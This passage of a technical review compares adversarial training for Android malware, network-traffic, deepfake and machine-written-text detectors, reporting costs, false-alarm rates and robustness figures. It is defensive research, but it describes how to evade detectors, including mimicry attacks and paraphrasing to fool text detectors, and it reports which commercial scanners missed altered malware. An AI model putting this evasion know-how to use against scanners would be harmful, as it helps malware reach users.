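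The extra training often helped little against transfer attacks. When the strongest mixture was computed on the other detectors, the ℓ∞ specialist caught 95.5% of the altered Drebin apps and 89.1% of those from Androzoo. The network trained on four attacks caught 94.2% and 85.6%, and the ensemble caught 97.3% and 93.9%. Under a different attack, which moves malware towards harmless apps, the network trained on four attacks did better than the specialist on Androzoo, catching 77.4% against 48.6%.

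Li and Li measured how closely the scores of each ensemble's members moved together on altered Drebin apps, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Under the strongest mixture, the average correlation was 0.39 in the diverse ensemble and 0.18 in the plain one. Training each member on a different attack seems to have made the members more alike, although the correlations vary a good deal between pairs.

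### More false alarms

All the adversarially trained detectors flagged more harmless apps. The table gives the shares of malware missed and harmless apps flagged when nobody attacks.

| Training | Missed, Drebin | False alarms, Drebin | Missed, Androzoo | False alarms, Androzoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| One attack, PGD with ℓ∞ step | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
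| One attack, Adam | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Four attacks, one network | 1.6% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Four attacks, ensemble | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Four attacks, diverse ensemble | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

A few percentage points in the false positive rate matter when most apps are harmless. Suppose an app store checks 10,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. At the Drebin rates, the undefended detector catches 96 of them and raises 32 false alarms. The ensemble catches 98 and raises 491 false alarms. Most of the ensemble's alarms are wrong, and an analyst has to look at 15 times as many harmless apps.

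Training on altered malware causes this because the detector learns to treat a wider range of apps as malicious. Li and Li also looked at which features the diverse ensemble relied on. One of the top five was a component of Google's advertising software, which is a weak indicator of whether an app is malicious. They suggest that the detector relies on such weak indicators because attackers tend not to change them.

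The ensemble did not reduce false alarms compared with the single network trained on the same attacks. With the image classifiers, by contrast, jointly trained pairs were more accurate on unaltered pictures than single networks.

### A second detector for altered inputs

*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) pairs a malware detector with an alteration detector, a network that estimates how unusual an input is. If the input looks normal, the system uses the malware detector's label. If the input looks altered, the system flags it as malware when the malware detector labels it malicious. Otherwise, it returns "not sure" and passes the app on for further analysis, so an attacker has to fool both networks.

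The alteration detector first learns to distinguish ordinary apps from noisy copies in which at least half the features have been set to their maximum. Both networks then train against an inner attack that maximises

$$J(x') = F(x') - \lambda\,\psi(x')$$

F is the malware detector's loss, ψ is the alteration detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to looking normal. The alteration detector's design makes ψ convex (bowl-shaped). Subtracting a sufficiently curved convex function from a smooth loss leaves a dome-shaped function with a single peak, so a gradient search can climb it without getting stuck on a lower peak.

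For an attack with T steps on d features, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x_T)}{J(x^*)-J(x_0)} \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{d}\,r\right)$$

Here x₀ is the original app, x_T is the result of the attack, and x* is the best possible alteration. The number r depends on the curvature of the two networks and cannot exceed 1. The left side is the share of the possible gain that the attack has not yet achieved.

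This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of steps. With 10,000 features, 50 steps guarantee at most 0.5% of the possible gain, and guaranteeing half of it takes at least 6,900 steps. PGD may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not prove it. The dome is also imperfect, because on one of the two test collections the measured curvature still had the wrong sign in some directions.

The full method, PAD-SMA, uses a merged search that tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ update at each step and keeps the one with the highest score. By the earlier count, each step takes about two passes instead of one, and each pass runs through two networks, so a 50-step search takes about 200 single-network passes per batch. "Max" with three 50-step attacks takes about 150, and a single attack takes 50.

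The measured training times follow the same order. Li and colleagues found that, on the same graphics processor, adversarial training took much longer than ordinary training, training on several attacks took longer still, and PAD-SMA took the longest. The table is ordered from shortest to longest training time. The Malscan dataset contains about 23,000 Android apps, half of them malicious. Every attacker here knows about the alteration detector if there is one.

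| Training | False alarms, Drebin | False alarms, Malscan | Five-round mixture, Drebin | Five-round mixture, Malscan | Mimicry, Drebin | Mimicry, Malscan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| One attack | 3.4% | 5.5% | 43.4% | 1.6% | 66.5% | 39.9% |
| Three attacks, "max" | 3.1% | 8.8% | 69.6% | 47.1% | 70.6% | 52.5% |
| PAD-SMA | 2.4% | 8.6% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 74.3% | 53.7% |

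PAD-SMA was 19 points more robust than "max" against the five-round mixture on Drebin and 36 points more robust on Malscan, with slightly fewer false alarms. The gain shrinks if the attacker can choose the method. PAD-SMA's lowest accuracy was only 5 points higher than that of "max" on Drebin and 7 points higher on Malscan, because mimicry, described below, worked nearly as well against PAD-SMA as against "max".

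The false-alarm figures leave out the "not sure" answers. In the attack tests, Li and colleagues set the alteration detector's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the validation apps. Someone must examine the rejected apps that the malware detector calls harmless.

An alteration detector does not help much by itself. Li and colleagues also tested one attached to an undefended malware detector. On Drebin, the combined system kept 96.6% accuracy against a one-round mixture aimed only at the malware detector, but 0.1% when the attacker aimed at both. Three older designs for detecting altered inputs also failed under the stronger test. PAD-SMA became robust because both of its networks were trained against an attacker who knows about both, but this training is also the slow part of the method.

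Some of PAD-SMA's results may overstate its robustness. Five attacks designed to get past alteration detectors did not lower its accuracy at all on either collection. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dome-shaped objective. But mimicry, which uses no gradients, did far more damage than any gradient attack, and this resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. It isn't proof, because mimicry also uses knowledge of what harmless apps look like, which a gradient doesn't provide. Even so, a developer who relied only on the gradient tests would overestimate this detector's robustness.

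Scanning time is less of a concern than training time. PAD-SMA took 1.7 seconds per Android app on Drebin and 8.9 seconds on Malscan with one processor core. Most of that time went to extracting features, since the networks run very fast. Extra networks of this size should therefore add little to scanning time.

### Attacks that imitate harmless apps

Mimicry changes a malicious app to resemble a harmless one as closely as the permitted changes allow. In the version tested above, the attacker does this with 30 harmless apps and uses a modified app that evades the detector, if there is one. That takes 30 forward computations, or about 15 passes, which is less work than any of the inner attacks used in training.

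Li and Li had found the same weakness. Their network trained on four attacks kept 80.4% accuracy on Drebin against mimicry with 30 apps, but only 22.9% on Androzoo. The ensemble reached 83.0% on Drebin and 48.9% on Androzoo. Li and Li suggest that malicious and harmless apps have more similar features in Androzoo, so the attacker has to change less. If an altered app has nearly the same features as a harmless one, a detector that reads only those features cannot flag the altered app without risking a false alarm on the harmless one.

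Developers can add mimicry to the training attacks with little extra training, but the detector becomes less accurate. False alarms therefore limit how much robustness to mimicry they can add before training time does. After PAD-SMA's original 50 epochs of training, Li and colleagues trained it on mimicry for 10 more. Accuracy under mimicry on Drebin rose from 74.3% to 83.6%, while accuracy on unaltered apps fell. When they retrained the system with ten times the weight on altered malware, accuracy under mimicry reached 85.3%, but the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 90.4% to 78.1%.

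### Choosing attacks and members as a game

The defences above fix their attacks in advance. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, instead let the mixture of attacks and the ensemble respond to each other. Their 2025 system, NashAE, detects malware from network traffic. The attacker chooses how much weight to give each attack, and the defender chooses how much weight to give each member:

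$$\min_{w_e}\,\max_{w_a}\; g(w_e, w_a)$$

The function g is the attack success rate, w_e holds the members' weights and w_a the attacks' weights. A small invented example shows why the defender might spread the weight:

| | All weight on member A | All weight on member B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 succeeds | 10% | 60% |
| Attack 2 succeeds | 50% | 20% |

If the defender uses only A, the attacker picks attack 2 and succeeds 50% of the time. If the defender uses only B, the attacker picks attack 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the defender weights A and B equally, and assuming that success rates change in proportion to the weights, both attacks succeed 35% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

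In a real ensemble, success rates need not change in proportion to the weights, so such a point may not exist. Zhuang and colleagues look for an approximate one with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next. This method suits problems where each trial is slow and there is no gradient to follow.

The ensemble also mixes neural networks with decision trees, which lack gradients. The attacker therefore adds random noise to the input many times and estimates the gradient from the changes in loss. With 50 noisy copies, each attack step would take 50 forward computations per member, equivalent to about 25 passes instead of one. Mixing types of model may make the members more diverse, but it makes the inner attack much slower.

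Zhuang and colleagues report that NashAE reached a stable detection rate after 15 iterations, 58% higher than that of advanced methods against their most powerful attacker. Elsewhere they report a lead of at least 40% over other methods. Each iteration is a round of the game, so the iteration count doesn't show how many hours or passes training took.

All the attacks in these tests are transfer attacks computed on a substitute ensemble. Zhuang and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that real attackers rarely know the target's details. The results therefore provide little evidence about white-box attacks, which caused the largest drops in the Android ensembles.

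### From feature vectors to working apps

Most of these results come from altered feature vectors, which may not match any working program. Podschwadt and Takabi alter app feature vectors. NashAE alters traffic features, then adjusts them to fit the ranges that the network protocol and the malware allow. Both Android studies also train on vectors, which avoids rebuilding an app at every attack step.

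Li and colleagues argue that robustness on feature vectors should carry over to real apps. Their inner attack may change any permitted feature independently, while a real attacker must also accept side effects, such as new calls that appear when another call is hidden. Every real alteration therefore lies within the set used in training, so a detector that resists the worst vector in that set also resists the worst real app. Li and Li use the same reasoning to argue for one large set, and both arguments have the same gap, since no practical search is certain to find the worst vector.

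Li and Li tested the detectors on actual apps, using a tool that disguises code by renaming variables, encrypting text, adding junk code and hiding calls. On Androzoo, applying all of these together cut the undefended detector's accuracy to 13.8%, compared with 48.3% for the network trained on four attacks and 100% for the ensemble. This is the ensemble's most impressive result, but the reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of 29 apps. On Drebin, the undefended detector still caught 90.7% of such apps, which left little room for improvement.

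Their other test used VirusTotal, a service that submits a file to more than 70 commercial scanners. They altered 800 malicious Drebin apps to fool the diverse ensemble, rebuilt them and submitted both versions. At least 24 scanners flagged about 99% of the originals. Most of the altered apps were flagged by fewer than 25 scanners. McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more of the altered apps than of the originals, while Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure were barely affected.

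An attack computed on a research model can thus weaken products whose design the attacker does not know. However, no altered app escaped every scanner. An app that 20 scanners flag would still count as malicious under the rule that Li and Li used to label Androzoo, which requires five scanners to flag an app.

Many of the altered apps may also have stopped working. Li and Li ran ten of them in an emulator and excluded two whose originals did not run either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. A scanner that does not flag a broken app has not missed a threat, so the VirusTotal result probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Taking an app apart and rebuilding it could also affect some scanners' results, whatever features the attacker changes.

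Li and colleagues checked 100 apps from each collection with a tool that presses buttons at random and records what the app does. On Drebin, 80 of the original apps passed, and between 65 and 68 still passed after alteration, depending on the attack. On Malscan, the number fell from 76 to between 58 and 65. At least three-quarters of the working apps seem to have kept working after alteration.

PAD-SMA detected more of these rebuilt apps than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, about as many as Microsoft, and fewer than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison favours the commercial scanners, because the attacker knew PAD-SMA's features but not theirs. Mimicry was the hardest of the three attacks for PAD-SMA on both rebuilt apps and vectors.

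## Experiments on detectors of deepfakes and machine-written text

FGSM and PGD work on deepfake detectors without modification, because a fake face is still fake after its pixels change slightly. The pass counts for image classifiers therefore apply to these detectors too. Text detectors need a different inner attack, in which the developer uses a language model to rewrite machine-written text.

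### Eleven strategies with the same number of altered images

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), a paper from the French defence and technology company Thales, tests whether using more attacks and more source models makes deepfake detectors more robust. "DUMB" stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, three ways an attacker's set-up can differ from the defender's.

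They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and of fakes made by four methods. Xception, UCF and RECCE work mainly on the pixels, while SPSL and SRM also look for traces of forgery in the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns). The three attacks are FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which alters both pixels and frequencies and was designed to fool detectors of generated images. Each attack may change a pixel by at most 9/255. The eleven strategies train on:

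- one attack, computed on the detector's own architecture (three strategies);
- two attacks, computed on its own architecture (three);
- all three attacks, computed on its own architecture (one);
- one attack, computed on several architectures (three);
- all three attacks, computed on all the architectures (one).

Altered images always make up 20% of the training set, divided equally among the attacks and sources. With three attacks and five sources, each combination supplies only 1.3% of the training set. The benchmark therefore tests the effect of diversity without changing the amount of training data.

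It also keeps the extra training time low, because the altered images are computed only once. Serrano and colleagues first train undefended detectors, use them to alter part of the training set, and then train each defended detector from scratch on the mixture. There is one altered image for every four clean ones, and PGD takes four passes per image, so computing all the PGD images takes about as many passes as one ordinary epoch on the clean images. FPBA takes longer because it tries five random frequency changes at each of four steps, which requires at least 20 passes per image if each change needs its own pass.

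Training the source models takes much more time than altering the images. To defend one detector with the simplest strategy, a team needs two training runs, one for an undefended copy and one for the final detector. The most diverse strategy needs six, five for undefended detectors and one for the final detector. If all the architectures train equally fast, the most diverse strategy takes three times as long as the simplest, unless the team already has the other detectors.

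### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three attacks and five detectors, so lower is better. "New data" means test images from Celeb-DF-V2, a collection of face-swap videos that none of the detectors were trained on.

| Training | Same data, same architecture | Same data, different architecture | New data, same architecture | New data, different architecture |
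|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several sources | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several sources | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several sources | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
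| Three attacks, all sources | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

According to the paper's text, PGD training reduces attack success from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is the undefended rate for PGD alone and the second is an average over three attacks. The undefended average over those three attacks is 85.7%. The table above omits the paper's "Surr" row, which looks like another strategy, because its values equal the means of the three strategies that use one attack and several sources.

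Diversity helped a great deal on familiar data. When the attacker used a different architecture, PGD training cut the attack's success rate from 68.7% to 34.2%. The rate fell to 14.4% when the same number of PGD images was spread over several sources, to 20.1% with three attacks on one source, and to 6.2% with all attacks and sources. In the 2017 ImageNet experiments, diversity mattered less than generating the attacks on a model other than the one being trained. Here even the simplest strategy does that, because the altered images come from an earlier, undefended copy of the model.

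However, the test favours the diverse strategies. All the altered test images come from the five undefended detectors, which appear to be the same models that supplied the altered training images. If so, a detector trained on all five sources is not tested on any new source, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tested on networks kept out of training. The 6.2% may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with a sixth architecture.

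None of the attacks use the gradients of the defended detector. The same-architecture column is a white-box test only for the undefended detectors. For the defended ones, the attacker knows the architecture but computes the attack on an undefended copy. An attacker with access to the defended detector could well exceed 1.1%.

Serrano and colleagues did test unfamiliar attacks, by training on two attacks and testing on the third. With a different source architecture, the third attack succeeded between 38.9% and 39.9% of the time, depending on which one it was. The average of 39.4% is far below the 68.7% measured without a defense, but almost twice the 20.1% measured when training covered all three attacks. About two-fifths of the improvement from training on all three therefore depended on training on the attack used in the test.

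The results for PGD training alone suggest why. On the same data and architecture, PGD fooled these detectors only 0.1% of the time on average, but FGSM, normally a weaker attack than PGD, fooled them 31% of the time, and FPBA 30%. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise the pattern that four PGD steps leave, which is much less useful than resisting small changes in general.

On new data, most strategies helped little or made the detectors worse. With a different source architecture, undefended detectors misclassified 55.8% of the images, compared with 57.0% for detectors trained on all attacks and sources and 66.0% for those trained on FGSM. Training on FPBA with several sources gave the lowest rate, 48.9%. Random guessing would misclassify 50% of the images, so none of these detectors was much use under attack. Some of the errors would have happened without an attack, because the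 undefended detectors had an AUC of only 79.8% on unaltered Celeb-DF-V2 images.

The paper reports that the most diverse strategy modestly reduced attack success on new data, although the average success rate rose slightly. It also reports a "mitigation rate", the relative fall in attack success. This rate is positive for PGD training on new data, even though the average success rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Averaging relative changes across detectors and attacks could produce such a mismatch, so the success rates are easier to interpret than the mitigation rate.

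Adversarial training barely harmed the detectors' ranking of unaltered images. On FaceForensics++, AUC fell from 95.4% without a defence to 94.3% with adversarial training on all attacks and sources. On Celeb-DF-V2, it rose from 79.8% to 82.9%. The Android detectors raised many more false alarms after adversarial training, but we can't tell from AUC whether these detectors did too.

### A separate part of the spectrum for each member

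*D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) is an ensemble of detectors that each use a different part of the frequency spectrum. Image generators leave traces across the whole spectrum, and a simple detector can do well with only about 6% of the frequencies, though not with so few of the pixels. Each member can therefore still recognise most fakes.

The developer first alters fake images with a 1,000-step attack and ranks the frequencies by how much the attack exploits them. The developer then assigns the frequencies to the ensemble members in turn, following the ranking. With eight frequencies and four members, the first member gets the frequencies ranked 1 and 5, the second gets 2 and 6, and so on. This prevents one member from receiving most of the vulnerable frequencies, which would make it easy to attack.

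Because no two members share a frequency, their loss gradients are always at right angles. GAL and TRS spend training time trying to separate the members' gradients, while D4 does it by construction. Hooda and colleagues use this property to limit the number k of independent directions in which an attacker can fool the ensemble. For one member with loss gradient g, an alteration of length at most ε and a loss increase γ needed for a mistake, k is about ε²‖g‖²/γ². For n similar members, when the attacker must fool all of them, it becomes

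$$k \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{n\,\gamma^2}$$

If one member has 100 such directions, an ensemble of four has 25. That makes a blind search harder, but an attacker who knows the gradients needs only one. The calculation also treats the loss as nearly linear, which is reasonable only if the members are smooth.

D4 still uses adversarial training. Each of its four members is a ResNet50, a common image network, trained against a 50-step PGD attack. By the usual count, this takes 51 passes per batch for each member and 204 for the ensemble. Hooda and colleagues give no training time, but their 78,000 training images make about 2,440 batches of 32. At 20 epochs, the maximum for their baseline detectors, training the ensemble would take nearly 10 million passes, compared with about 49,000 for ordinary training of one network. They also use the TRADES loss, which adds some work,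 and the 1,000-step attack to rank frequencies.

The main test used six black-box attacks, which submit altered images to the detector and observe its outputs, making up to 50,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate of the best attack. ARDD is an earlier ensemble of three different architectures, and ARDD-AT is an adversarially trained version that uses other architectures. Average precision measures how well a detector separates unaltered fakes from real images, and 100% is perfect.

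| Detector | Passes per batch | Best attack's success | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDD | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD-AT | about 230 | 97% | 100% |
| One network, whole spectrum | 51 | 93% | 98% |
| D4, four networks | 204 | 28% | 93% |

The figure for ARDD-AT assumes that its 150-step attack runs on the fake half of each batch. The comparison with D4 is rough because the passes go through different networks, but the two ensembles need a similar number of passes and only D4 resists the attacks. Hooda and colleagues tested 100 images per detector, so sampling error could put D4's true rate between about 20% and 37%, still far below 93%.

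D4 also resisted attacks when it was trained on fakes from two other image generators, with best-attack success rates of 15% and 0%. It did less well on fakes from GANs, an older type of generator it had not been trained on, where its average precision was 59% to 67% even without an attack.

Hooda and colleagues leave white-box attacks on deepfake detectors to future work. Their white-box test on CIFAR-10, which they turned into a choice between animals and vehicles, gives some reason for caution. The four-member ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 59.8% at ε = 1/255 to 1.2% at ε = 4/255. They suspect that the frequencies contain less redundant information for that task.

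The single network in the same test was also adversarially trained, but it scored 1.7% at 1/255. Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarially trained network scored 45.7% at 8/255 on the harder ten-class task, so Hooda and colleagues' adversarial training seems to have had little effect on the single network. If the same is true of their deepfake detector, some of D4's large lead comes from a weak baseline.

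### A ready-made set of altered images

A developer could download altered images instead of computing attacks. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides 216,000 of them, made by altering each of 24,000 real and generated images with three attacks at three limits on the size of the change (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255). Each attack increases the average loss of seven detectors, so that the altered images are likely to fool other detectors too.

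In their timings, retraining the detectors again accounts for most of the one-off work. The attack on the seven detectors took 8 hours on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. They retrained four of the seven because the published versions did poorly on these images, and each retraining took up to 18 hours on four A100s. That could add up to 288 processor-hours, or 36 times as much as the attack. Anyone who downloads the set avoids both the attack and the retraining.

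Using many sources mattered because attacks transferred mainly within families of detectors. Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Alterations computed on any one of these three reduced the AUC of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5% at a limit of 16/255. An attack computed on six detectors reduced the AUC of the seventh by 55% to 98%, whichever one was left out. (The paper's "attack success rate" is this relative fall in AUC, so its figures aren't comparable with the shares of misclassified images used elsewhere.) A training set made with a single source could therefore leave a detector exposed to attacks computed on another family.

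The finished set is less effective against detectors unrelated to the original seven. At 16/255, it reduced the AUC of four simple detectors by 13% to 28%, and that of five recently published ones by 20% to 81%. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore present RAID as a way to show that a detector is vulnerable, but not to prove that it is robust, since a different attack might still defeat a detector that does well.

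The RAID paper proposes its dataset for testing and reports no training experiment with it in the main text. Serrano and colleagues also computed their adversarial images once, and training on them greatly reduced attack success on familiar data, which suggests that a set like RAID could help in training. But stored images do not adapt to the detector, and the same results show that the robustness may carry over only slightly to new data.

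RAID has other limits as training data. It contains only 24,000 distinct images, four-fifths of them generated, and the alterations are not designed to survive compression or resizing. New image generators will also make it outdated. A developer who trains on it would need a different set for testing, because a good score on familiar alterations would be weak evidence that the detector can handle new ones.

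### Training a detector against a rewriting model

A stored set cannot respond as the detector improves, but a rewriting model can. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, train a paraphraser and a text detector against each other. Both start as pretrained language models. Training works as follows:

1. A third language model, which stays frozen, reads the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of each human document and writes a continuation. This happens once.
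2. The paraphraser rewrites the machine-written texts.
3. The detector estimates the probability that each rewrite is human-written, and the paraphraser receives that probability as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rewrites more likely.
4. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the detector stops improving on separate validation data.

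The detector's loss for a human text x_h, a machine text x_m and its rewrite x_p is

$$L = -\log D(x_h) - \lambda\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big) - \lambda\log\big(1-D(x_p)\big)$$

where D is the estimated probability that a text is human-written. Each human text comes with two machine texts, and the weight λ corrects the imbalance. With λ = 0.5, the two machine texts together count as much as the human one.

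This is still a minimum over a maximum, but PGD starts its search again for every input, while the paraphraser learns from what has fooled the detector before and applies it to new texts. The drawback is that the developer has to train a second language model and generate text throughout training. Hu and colleagues used 160,000 human documents and limited the machine-written versions to 200 tokens. If the rewrites are about as long, one pass through the data requires up to 32 million tokens from the paraphraser.

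RADAR was tested on texts from eight language models in four collections. On unparaphrased texts, it performed about as well as other detectors. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the texts, RADAR's AUC was 31.64% higher than that of the best existing detector. RADAR was not trained against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so this result is better evidence of general robustness than a test with the paraphraser used in training would be.

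*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) introduces GREATER, in which the attacker finds the words that matter most to the detector's decision and changes them. The attacker and detector update together during training. To measure the effect of these joint updates, one experiment replaces the changing attacker with a fixed set of altered texts. The table gives the success rate of paraphrasing attacks after each epoch.

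| Epoch | Fixed altered texts | Attacker updated with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 21.9% |

Further training on the fixed texts reduced attack success to about 34%, still well above the rate after three epochs of training with the updated attacker. A ready-made set can thus replace part of the attack generation, but in this experiment extra epochs did not make up for not updating the attacker. The gap might be smaller for images or for a more varied set of texts.

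### Training with few examples

RADAR used 160,000 documents, but a developer may have only a few dozen labelled examples of the texts that matter. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, designed REACT for training sets of 32 to 256 texts. Their rewriting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, stays frozen and improves through better examples in its prompt. For every training text, REACT goes through these steps:

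1. A small substitute detector scores a pool of texts and picks the most human-like and the most machine-like.
2. The rewriting model receives both, with instructions to imitate the human-like one and avoid the style of the other.
3. The real detector labels the rewrite, and the substitute trains on that label.
4. The real detector trains on the original text and the rewrite. An extra "contrastive" loss pulls its internal representations of the two together if both count as machine-written, and pushes them apart if the original is human.
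5. The rewrite joins the pool.

Duan and colleagues include the substitute because they assume an attacker who sees only the detector's labels. Rewrites of human texts also count as machine-written, which gives the detector more training data.

The REACT paper lists longer training as a limitation. REACT trains on clean texts for three epochs and then adversarially for three more, so 256 texts require 768 rewrites of up to 512 tokens each. This is manageable on the two RTX 4090 graphics cards used in the experiments. But the algorithm also rescores the whole pool for each training text, and the pool grows with every rewrite. Training on 32 texts takes about 7,600 scorings, while training on 256 takes about 491,000, or 64 times as many for eight times the data. A developer with a large training set would have to rescore less often or limit the pool.

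All the trained detectors in the comparison start from RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy on unattacked texts, averaged over four collections. The spread is the average standard deviation across three runs that used different random samples of training texts.

| Training | Accuracy, 32 texts | Spread | Accuracy, 256 texts | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 2.6 | 94.9% | 1.9 |
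| RADAR | 76.8% | 11.3 | 91.0% | 7.1 |
| GREATER | 71.7% | 8.4 | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| REACT | 90.9% | 1.6 | 96.4% | 0.7 |

With 32 texts, the two older adversarial methods were less accurate than ordinary training and varied widely between runs, so one run of RADAR could be a poor guide to the next. REACT was more accurate and more stable. With 256 texts, its lead over GREATER shrank to 0.4 points, within the spread. Neither older method was designed for so little data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform with thousands of examples.

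A detector with high accuracy can also wrongly flag many human texts. When Duan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts, REACT caught 80.8% of machine texts on average, compared with 76.3% for GREATER, 73.1% for ordinary training and 68.8% for RADAR. The spread for REACT was 8.2 points, so its lead over GREATER is uncertain. In the hardest collection, with only 32 training texts, REACT caught 33%, fewer than some detectors that need no training.

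The robustness tests used four attacks, which replace words, paraphrase, translate the text into German and back, or prompt a large language model to imitate human writing. Their average success rate against REACT was 10.0%. Across the 16 combinations of collection and training size, this rate was on average 3.7 points lower than the rate against the best competing detector in each combination. Counting only the most successful attack, the difference was 8.2 points.

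Part of the benefit depends on the quality of the rewrites. Duan and colleagues also trained versions of REACT without the retrieved examples or without the contrastive loss. They report no attack success for ordinary training in two of the 16 settings, where its accuracy was too low to make the figure meaningful. Over the other 14, the averages are:

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% |
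| REACT with a plain instruction to rewrite | 16.9% |
| REACT without the contrastive loss | 12.6% |
| REACT | 7.6% |

Running a language model throughout training with a plain instruction gained only 2.2 points. In the hardest collection, with 256 texts, it raised attack success from 28.5% to 61.7%, while the complete method reduced it to 20.1%. Extra training time spent on weak rewrites may therefore help a detector little or make it worse.

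REACT also did well on unfamiliar texts. Trained on student essays and tested on a separate collection of questions and answers, it was 86.6% accurate, while the other trained detectors averaged between 35% and 53%. But RADAR's result looks unreliable, because it scored exactly 35.4% in every run at every training size, which would be very unlikely if the runs had produced different detectors.

### The attacker's computing budget

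These success rates all depend on how much computation the attacker uses. *D4* estimates that 50,000 queries cost roughly $50 to $75 on commercial image services. The strongest attack it tested succeeded more than 80% of the time against every baseline within 20,000 queries, or $20 to $30 per image. Against D4, the same attack succeeded 28% of the time even with 50,000 queries. The attacker has to buy queries for each new image, whereas the defender's additional training is a one-time expense.

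*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2024) studies the balance between attack and defence for language models that classify text, on tasks that include spam filtering. It increases each side's computation separately, then projects which side would gain if both kept growing. An attacker can use more computation by running the attack for more steps or by using a larger model to write it. Robustness measured at one level of attack computation therefore can't show whether the defender's extra training would still help against an attacker with more.

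The experiments on deepfakes and text differ in how far they test detectors against attacks unlike those used in training. Duan and colleagues trained REACT with a rewriting model of 3 billion parameters, but one of their test attacks used DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model. Serrano and colleagues tested their deepfake detectors with the same four-step PGD attack that they used in training, so their detectors might do considerably worse against an attack with more steps.

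## Experiments with cheaper adversarial training

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, so most methods for reducing that computation shorten the attack, start it later or run it on fewer inputs. Ensembles get the same proportional saving. If training one member takes 2 passes per batch instead of the 11 needed with a 10-step attack, training three members jointly takes 6 instead of 33, which is fewer than one member needs with the 10-step attack. However, nearly all the experiments used individual image classifiers. Only the last one described here, on text, botnets and malware, included detectors.

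### One backward computation for two gradients

A PGD step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a training update needs the gradient with respect to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues get both from the same backward computation in a method they call "free" training:

1. Compute the loss on a batch with the current alteration added.
2. Compute both gradients in one backward computation.
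3. Update the weights, and move the alteration by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, staying within the limit.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then use the alteration as the starting point for the next batch.

The second gradient adds little work because the two calculations share most of their terms, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. With m updates per batch, training goes through the data only 1/m as often, which keeps the total number of updates constant. For m = 8, the running example's 100 epochs become 12.5, and the total is 100,000 passes, the same as for ordinary training.

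The table gives Shafahi and colleagues' results, with ε = 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Training | Minutes | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-step PGD | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free, m = 8 | 780 | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7-step PGD | 5,157 | 59.9% | 22.8% |
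| ImageNet | Free, m = 4 | 3,016 | 60.2% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet | 2-step PGD | 10,435 | 64.1% | 36.3% |

On the small images, free training was about seven times as fast as PGD training and lost no robustness. On ImageNet, it was 4.5 points less robust than training with only two PGD steps. Shafahi and colleagues reduced that gap to under half a point with a larger network, but it took 2.4 times as long to train, which cut the saving in training time from about 70% to 30%. PGD training would probably have benefited from the larger network too.

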